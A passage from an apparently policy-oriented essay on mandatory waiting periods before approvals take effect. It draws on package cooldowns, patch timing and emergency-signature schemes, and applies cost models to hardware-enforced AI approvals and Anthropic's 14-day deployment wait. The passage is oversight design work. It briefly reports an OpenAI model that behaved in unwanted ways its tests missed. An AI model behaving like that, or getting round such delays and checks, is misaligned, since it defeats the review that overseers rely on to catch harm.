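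Cooldowns also leave gaps. Security updates often bypass them, and so does a programmer who installs a package by hand with a tool that has no cooldown. For one type of package, Dependabot measures age from the date of the underlying code rather than the date of release. In Nesbitt's example, code that is 100 days old but was released yesterday passes a seven-day cooldown immediately.

### Who finds the malware if everyone waits

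In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* (2026), Cal Paterson objects that people who use cooldowns protect themselves by leaving others to take the risk. He describes those who update immediately as unpaid, unwitting testers. When they get hacked, everybody notices, the registry removes the release, and the people who waited are safe. He doubts that a whole community could decently adopt such a rule. The rule also has a practical problem, because if everyone waited a week, the first victims might appear a week later.

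Woodruff replied that people who wait rely mainly on security companies, which scan new releases and have a financial interest in finding malware first. He also thought some people would always want the newest version and accept the risk. Paterson himself thinks the automatic scanners are getting good.

How strong this reply is depends on how many attacks the scanners would find without any victims. A simple model shows why the record so far can't settle it. Suppose that scanners and reviewers find a malicious release at a rate of $s$ per day, and that victims would reveal it at a rate of $v$ per day if everyone installed it at once. If a share $w$ of users waits for $D$ days, the chance that nobody has found the malware when the wait ends is

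$$e^{-(s+v(1-w))D}$$

The table uses a seven-day wait and two invented cases. In both, $s+v=1$, so the average time to discovery is one day if nobody waits.

| Share of users who wait | Scanners and victims find equally much ($s=0.5$, $v=0.5$) | Victims find nearly everything ($s=0.05$, $v=0.95$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 2% | 36% |
| 100% | 3% | 70% |

The two cases look the same when few people wait, as was true at the time of Woodruff's ten attacks. When everyone waits, the delay works well in the first case but usually fails in the second. A compulsory wait for AI approvals would make everyone wait, so the bottom row would always apply.

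Paterson proposes a queue at the registry. A new release would be public at once, but the registry would not distribute it for some days. Scanners and volunteer testers could examine it during that time, and nobody else could install it by accident. Debian, an operating system built from free software, similarly holds a new package for 2 to 10 days before moving it into its "testing" version. Woodruff agreed that a queue would be better, but thought it would be hard to take instant publication away from people who are used to it. When Brockmeier wrote in April 2026, registries such as PyPI had announced no plans for a queue.

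The queue would also let the registry notify a package's authors that a release is pending. Paterson points out that in most of these attacks the authors had not authorised the release, so a message could expose the theft. A similar message would alert a signing authority that its key had been stolen, and the authority could block the approval without judging the specification.

One reader of Brockmeier's article complained that a queue would slow down anyone who maintains several packages that build on each other. If each package has to wait seven days before work on the next can start, four packages take 28 days. AI specifications may depend on each other in the same way. Publishing them together would let the waits run at the same time and let reviewers see how the parts interact.

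A queue needs some faster route for urgent repairs, which attackers will try to use, as they did at Beanstalk.

### Reviewing an approval that has no victims

A compulsory wait for AI approvals is a queue like Paterson's, so it avoids the free-rider problem. Because nobody can go first and get hurt, there is no early victim to warn the others, and reviewers have to find every bad approval by examining it.

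Package scanners have an easier task than those reviewers. *An Empirical Study of Observability Limits in Advanced Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2026) analysed 16,272 known malicious packages. Among those with a recorded trigger, about 96% became active on installation, so a scanner can often install the package on an isolated computer and watch what it does. Only about 40% had a recorded method of hiding, and most of those used Base64, a standard encoding that any computer can reverse instantly. These figures cover only detected malware, and undetected malware is presumably better hidden. But a specification that leaves out a pathogen does nothing suspicious when it is installed, and there is no stolen password or strange network connection to find.

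Reviewers could make up for some of this by trying to abuse the specification during the wait. They could run a copy of the proof checker that isn't connected to any machine and have AI systems look for dangerous orders that pass. If an order for the missing pathogen had a valid proof, they would have discovered the gap much as an early victim would, but without any harm. They could also give the order to the bodies with veto keys, which would shorten the argument about whether the gap is real. Testing would find only the dangers that somebody thinks to test for, and reviewers would need to keep the tests secret until the approval had been blocked.

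Somebody also has to pay for the checking. Security companies scan packages because their customers use them and because finding malware is good publicity. Specialists who read specifications for DNA synthesis have no such market yet, so public money or rewards for finding faults would probably have to fund their work.

If reviewers find the fault before activation, they avoid the trouble of withdrawing something that has already spread. *Beyond Takedown* (Bae and Yagemann, 2026) identified 2,289 malicious versions of packages for the Go programming language. At least 99.4% of those that had disappeared from GitHub were still available through the service that distributes copies to Go programmers. Many copies of a vetoed approval may also survive, but no device would accept them.

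An expert quoted in ReversingLabs' article on cooldowns warns that attackers will make malware stay inactive until the cooldown is over. That is harder with an AI specification, because its logged text can't change later. But the text can still become outdated. A list of pathogens may be complete when ten specialists read it and have a gap a year later because somebody has designed a new one. No wait before activation would catch that, which is another reason for approvals to expire.

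## How long to wait, and what to do in an emergency

A two-day wait gave Compound's members just enough time to bargain, and a one-week wait would have stopped most of the package attacks that Woodruff examined. Neither figure applies to approvals for AI hardware, where reviewers may need longer and a mistake may do far more damage. A simple cost model shows what the right wait depends on.

### The cost of one more day

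Suppose an authority has signed and published an approval. Let $D$ be the wait in days, $c$ the cost of each day of waiting, $q$ the chance that the approval is harmful, and $H$ the loss if a harmful approval takes effect. With unlimited time, reviewers would find the fault with probability $d$, and when they do find it they need $m$ days on average. (In this section $m$ is not the merge delay, and $q$ is a probability and not a time.) If a fault that reviewers can find is equally likely to turn up on any day until they find it, the expected cost is

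$$E(D) = cD + qH\left(1-d\left(1-e^{-D/m}\right)\right)$$

One more day costs $c$ and reduces the expected loss by $\frac{qHd}{m}e^{-D/m}$. This saving shrinks as the wait goes on, because reviewers have already found most of what they are going to find. The best wait is the point where the two are equal:

$$D^* = m\,\ln\frac{qHd}{cm}$$

If $qHd$ is smaller than $cm$, the logarithm is negative and the best wait is zero, because even the first day of waiting loses more than it saves.

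To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an approval has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $10 billion loss, so the expected loss $qH$ is $10 million. Each day of waiting costs $100,000. Reviewers would eventually find 80% of faults, taking five days on average to find them. The best wait is then $5\ln 16$, or about 14 days.

| Wait | Cost of waiting | Expected loss left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
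| none | $0 | $10 million | $10 million |
| 7 days | $0.7 million | $4.0 million | $4.7 million |
| 14 days | $1.4 million | $2.5 million | $3.9 million |
| 30 days | $3.0 million | $2.0 million | $5.0 million |
| 90 days | $9.0 million | $2.0 million | $11.0 million |

Faults that the reviewers would never find account for $2 million of the $2.5 million left after 14 days, so no wait can remove that $2 million. The exact length is not critical, since halving or doubling the wait adds less than $1 million, but a 90-day wait would be worse than none.

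In the model, the full loss follows as soon as a harmful approval takes effect. That fits a copied AI model, but it overstates the danger of anything that people could still withdraw in time. The model also leaves out the time needed to turn a finding into a veto, which has to be added to $D^*$. For deliberate abuse, it probably underestimates the benefit of waiting, because it treats $q$ as fixed, whereas a signer who expects others to block a bad approval has less reason to sign it.

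### Weak review and losses without a price

If reviewers would find only 20% of faults, the best wait falls to seven days and $8.5 million of expected loss remains. Below 5%, the best wait is zero, because waiting achieves almost nothing with these reviewers, not because the approval is safe. The money should go into better reviewers. In the original example, raising $d$ from 80% to 90% saves about $940,000 per approval, while extending the wait beyond 14 days only adds cost.

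Slower reviewers need a longer wait, up to a point. If they take ten days on average, the best wait is 21 days. As review slows further, the best wait peaks at 29 days and then falls, because very slow review isn't worth waiting for.

$H$ is the most contentious number, but the wait grows with the logarithm of $H$, so each tenfold increase in $H$ adds only 11.5 days.

| Expected loss without review, $qH$ | Best wait | Loss that no wait removes |
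|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 2 days | $0.2 million |
| $10 million | 14 days | $2 million |
| $100 million | 25 days | $20 million |
| $10 billion | 48 days | $2 billion |

Two people whose estimates of the loss differ by a factor of a thousand would therefore choose 14 days and 48 days, and they could probably compromise. They would disagree much more about whether to approve at all. The formula assumes the approval will go ahead, but approving makes sense only if the benefit exceeds the total cost, which is $3.9 million in the main example and about $2 billion in the last row. Someone who counts human extinction as an infinite loss would never approve, whatever the benefit or the wait.

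Officials who cannot agree on $H$ could instead set a limit on the risk. If the chance of harm before review is 1 in 1,000, a limit of 1 in 4,000 again requires a wait of 14 days, and a limit of 1 in 4,900 requires 26 days. No wait can reduce the risk to 1 in 5,000, because the reviewers miss a fifth of faults no matter how long they have.

This still requires an estimate of $d$, which an authority could get by planting known gaps in test specifications and counting how many the reviewers find. The estimate would probably be too optimistic, since a clever attacker hides a gap better than a tester does.

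### Delayed fixes and harmless changes

A waiting period mostly delays harmless releases and approvals. In *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old*, the software developer Bruno Jurković (2026) describes blocking the installation of new JavaScript and Python packages at his company for seven days. The system refused 71 downloads in its first 12 days, and the ones he looked at were ordinary releases. Similarly, if one AI safety approval in 1,000 is harmful, making every approval wait also delays 999 harmless ones.

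Waiting is much more dangerous when the approval fixes an error. Suppose somebody notices that a pathogen is missing from the list, and the authority publishes a corrected version. Any attacker can see from the log entry what the current list lacks, and the hardware keeps using that list until the wait is over.

The same formula covers this case if $c$ includes the risk of leaving the gap open. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance per day that somebody uses the gap to cause the $10 billion loss, each day of waiting costs over $10 million on average. The best wait is then zero, as it is for any daily chance above roughly 1 in 6,000. A rule that made every change wait 14 days would therefore be bad for repairs, even if it were right for all other changes.

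### When to install a security patch

System administrators have long faced a version of this choice. A security patch can break the computer it is meant to protect, but an unpatched computer is open to attack. Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, compared the two risks. They advise installing a patch at the earliest time $t$ when

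$$p_{\text{fail}}(t)\,e_{\text{recover}} + e_{\text{patch}} \le p_{\text{breach}}(t)\,e_{\text{breach}}$$

Here $p_{\text{fail}}$ is the chance that the patch has a fault nobody has noticed yet, and $p_{\text{breach}}$ is the chance of a break-in if the patch is not installed. The $e$ terms are the expenses of recovering from a bad patch, installing the patch and recovering from a break-in. As time passes, $p_{\text{fail}}$ falls because other people try the patch, and $p_{\text{breach}}$ rises because attackers learn about the flaw.

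The paper covers 136 publicly listed flaws from 1999 to 2001, of which 24 had no patch to study. Suppliers later revised or withdrew 20 of the patches for the other 112, and three of the revised patches were faulty too. According to Shostack, a co-author, most replacements came within about 30 days. The curve of resolved problems flattened at about 10 and 30 days after release, so the paper recommends that administrators who cannot estimate their risk of a break-in patch at one of those two times.

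Half of the faults became known within 17.5 days, but the average was 64 days and the slowest took 500. With a median of 17.5 days, the average would be only about 25 if a fault not yet found were equally likely to be discovered on any day, as in the cost model above. Some faults evidently take far longer to find than that model predicts. Some of the 92 patches without a known fault may also have faults that nobody noticed.

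The total cost is lowest when one cost is falling exactly as fast as the other is rising. Beattie and colleagues instead choose the time when the two costs are equal and say, incorrectly, that this minimises the total. In the 14-day example, setting the cost of waiting equal to the loss that review could still remove would give a wait of ten days. The difference in total cost is small, about $160,000.

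Beattie and colleagues admit in a footnote that their advice would work much less well if everyone followed it. Package cooldowns have the same weakness. A compulsory wait would apply to everyone, so the paper's 10 and 30 days are no guide to how long it should be.

The risk of leaving a flaw unpatched has probably changed since 2002. The 2002 paper cites a research project in which computers deliberately left with flaws that had been public for months were compromised within days of going online. It also cites a study showing that attacks on a flaw peaked long after the patch appeared. At the time, an attacker usually had to work out from a patch what it fixed, or wait for somebody else's attack program. AI systems can now do much of that work, so an unpatched flaw is likely to become dangerous sooner. Advice to wait 30 days before installing a security patch would be hard to defend without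 fresh measurements.

### Letting restrictions take effect at once

One way to keep the waiting period from delaying repairs is to apply it only to changes that loosen restrictions. A change that only adds restrictions would take effect immediately, as revoking a DNS key does.

Somebody still has to decide which changes only restrict. The signing authority has an obvious reason to mislabel a change, but proof-checking hardware could settle the question itself. If $S(a)$ means that a specification permits action $a$, the device would demand a proof that

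$$S_{\text{new}}(a) \Rightarrow S_{\text{old}}(a) \quad\text{for every action } a$$

Adding a pathogen to the forbidden list passes this test easily. Deleting one fails it, even though the text gets shorter.

A change can pass the test and still do harm. A new ban could stop a vaccine laboratory from ordering the DNA it needs during an outbreak. Aarne and Petrie worry about rules that slow down a type of AI chip used mainly by one country, which would also count as restrictions. An emergency restriction should therefore lapse after a fixed time unless the authority confirms it through the ordinary procedure. Returning to the old rules needs no new waiting period because they already went through one. But if the people who have to confirm the restriction can't agree, a real gap reopens.

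Aarne and Petrie also describe the opposite arrangement, a ratchet under which the rules on a chip can only become more permissive. It is meant to protect owners from future abusive rules. The simplest version lets owners skip any update they dislike, but then nobody can make them fix a security flaw. States that want this protection will be reluctant to accept instant restrictions.

A compromise might use another idea from Aarne and Petrie, the baseline ruleset, which is a strict set of rules, agreed in advance, that a chip returns to when its current rules expire. The baseline would always allow small computations, so it could never shut an owner out completely. In an emergency, the authority could switch chips to it without writing new rules in a hurry. Aarne and Petrie expect the baseline to be very hard to build into early versions of the hardware.

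Many repairs require withdrawing one approval and granting another, as when a corrected program replaces a faulty one. The withdrawal can take effect immediately, but the corrected program has to wait 14 days, and nobody can run either program in the meantime. If a hospital or a power grid depends on the program, the authority needs a faster way to approve the replacement.

### Faster approval with more signatures

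An authority with seven key-holders might ordinarily require five signatures and a 14-day wait, but allow an approval after one day if all seven sign. This makes the fast route harder to abuse with stolen keys or bribes.

Requiring all seven key-holders to approve also makes the emergency route less reliable just when people need it. If each key-holder has a 90% chance of being available within the hour, at least five of the seven are available 97% of the time, but all seven only 48% of the time. An available holder can also refuse. Aarne and Petrie note that decisions get slower as the number of approvers grows, and that if all must agree, the approver most willing to take risks decides when a new restriction is acceptable. For an emergency permission, the most cautious approver decides, and that person may be wrong.

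Requiring more signatures offers little protection against a mistake that all the signers make. An attacker could stage an incident and supply the "repair", and all seven key-holders would see the same false evidence. Attackers will look for such a route, as the Beanstalk attacker did.

A narrower exception leaves less room for abuse. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026), by the forum user annawang, proposes that AI developers wait before using a new model internally, but that an auditor could release one named checkpoint (a saved version of a model) to deal with a specific incident. Its example is a corrected model that could counter one already causing damage. A standards or legislative body would then confirm or revoke the permission.

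Confirmation after the event helps little if the harm is irreversible, and hardware can't detect whether somebody is using a checkpoint for the stated incident. An emergency approval should therefore also name the machines it applies to and expire within days. An operator could still misuse the approval before it expires, but on fewer machines.

### Starting small

A trial on a few machines can reveal faults that reviewers miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, which behaved in unwanted ways that the company's earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to design new tests, improved its training and monitoring, and then restored limited access. The case shows that $d$ is below 1 even when a developer tests its own model before use, and that some of the faults it misses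 appear only in real work.

Trials are much less effective against rare or deliberate faults. If one order in 100,000 would exploit a gap in a specification, a trial of 10,000 orders has only about a 10% chance of including one. An attacker who knows about the trial can wait for it to end.

Small trials also don't limit every kind of harm. A trial on 1% of machines cuts the damage by 99% if damage is proportional to the number of machines, as it was with CrowdStrike's faulty update. But if one machine is enough to copy a powerful AI model or order a pathogen, the trial carries nearly the full risk. No machine should accept an approval that could allow this kind of harm until the full waiting period has passed.

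### Longer waits for what cannot be undone

A fixed wait is too long for trivial changes and too short for dangerous ones, so the wait could increase with the harm that would remain after the approval was withdrawn. The cost model gives rough waits of two days for an approval whose worst effects people could mostly repair, 14 days for a more serious one, and about seven weeks for one that might permit an irreversible disaster.

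In the proposal for AI models, annawang suggests lengthening the wait over time, from ten days to possibly 90, for another reason: more capable models may have problems that short tests don't reveal, such as those that appear only in long tasks or when many copies work together. In the cost model, that means a larger $m$.

The classification is the weak point, because a signing authority in a hurry will tend to put its approvals in the class with the shortest wait. The safest default is the longest wait, shortened only if independent reviewers agree that the effects are reversible, although this makes the reviewers another target for pressure.

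An authority could also split a dangerous change into several small ones. Ten changes might each look reversible and wait only two days, but together permit something that none would alone. To prevent this, reviewers should compare each new specification with the last version that went through the longest wait, not just with the previous version. If the accumulated difference is large, the whole set should go through that wait.

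Aarne and Petrie discuss a stricter starting point for use just after a serious AI accident. New chips would refuse all large computations, and approvers would then add exceptions for types of work they had found safe. Each exception loosens the rules, so it would have to wait before taking effect. The default is safe, but as algorithms improve, computations below the size limit could become dangerous too, and a limit fixed at the start would still allow them.

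### Anthropic's 14-day wait

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei announced that, as an experiment, the company would wait 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier of capabilities for research aimed at making future models more capable. The promise, which Häggström (2026) quotes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, does not restrict other uses. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents this and other measures as voluntary first steps towards a law.

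Anthropic's 14-day wait matches the invented example above only by coincidence. It is mainly meant to slow a feedback loop in which each model speeds up the development of the next. Amodei would like the law to require 60 to 90 days at first and to let an agency extend the period. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes Anthropic's shorter wait to competition and pressure from investors, and adds that Anthropic may lengthen it.

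Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, expects a 14-day wait to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. For a wait of 60 to 90 days, Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) gives delays of about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for office work. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts, and they assume that the developer keeps to the wait throughout.

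Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delay is short because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström gets 84 days by assuming six more generations of models and no progress during each wait. He still considers this hopelessly inadequate and thinks the company should stop.

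The 37 days are a benefit if every developer waits, but if only one waits, they are roughly how far it falls behind its rivals. A company choosing its own wait counts all of that loss in $c$ but bears only a small part of $H$, so it will tend to choose a shorter wait than society would want. For a complete pause in training, Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, suggests that a company could limit the loss by stopping on its own and resuming if the others did not follow. Irving concedes that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were responding, which companies are not used to doing.

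Anthropic's wait differs from a hardware-enforced wait in who controls it. The table also includes the proposed law for AI models, which lies between the two.

| | Anthropic's experiment | annawang's proposal | Wait enforced by hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock starts | when training ends | when an auditor receives the model's hash | when the log publishes the approval |
| Blocked during the wait | research to improve future models | all internal use except safety testing | any use that needs the approval |
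| Who decides what it covers | the company | the developer at first, with a penalty if it is wrong | the rules already on the device |
| What prevents early use | the company's word | the law and the auditor | the device's refusal |

Anthropic can shorten or abandon its 14-day wait at any time, and no outside body can veto the model's use when the wait ends. METR staff now work inside the company and may be able to see whether it keeps its promise to wait, but detecting a breach would not prevent it.

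The company can also keep using the new model for other work during the wait. Similarly, *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying public releases unless development and internal use wait as well, because otherwise the developer keeps a capability that nobody else has.

Hardware would have trouble enforcing Anthropic's rule as written. A chip can check the hash of the model it is about to run, but it can't easily detect whether an engineer is using that model to improve the next one or to repair a website. The broader ban in annawang's proposal would be easier to build in. Until a new model's wait was over, only chips in machines set aside for safety testing would run it. The developer would lose more with each day of waiting, because it couldn't use the model for other work either.
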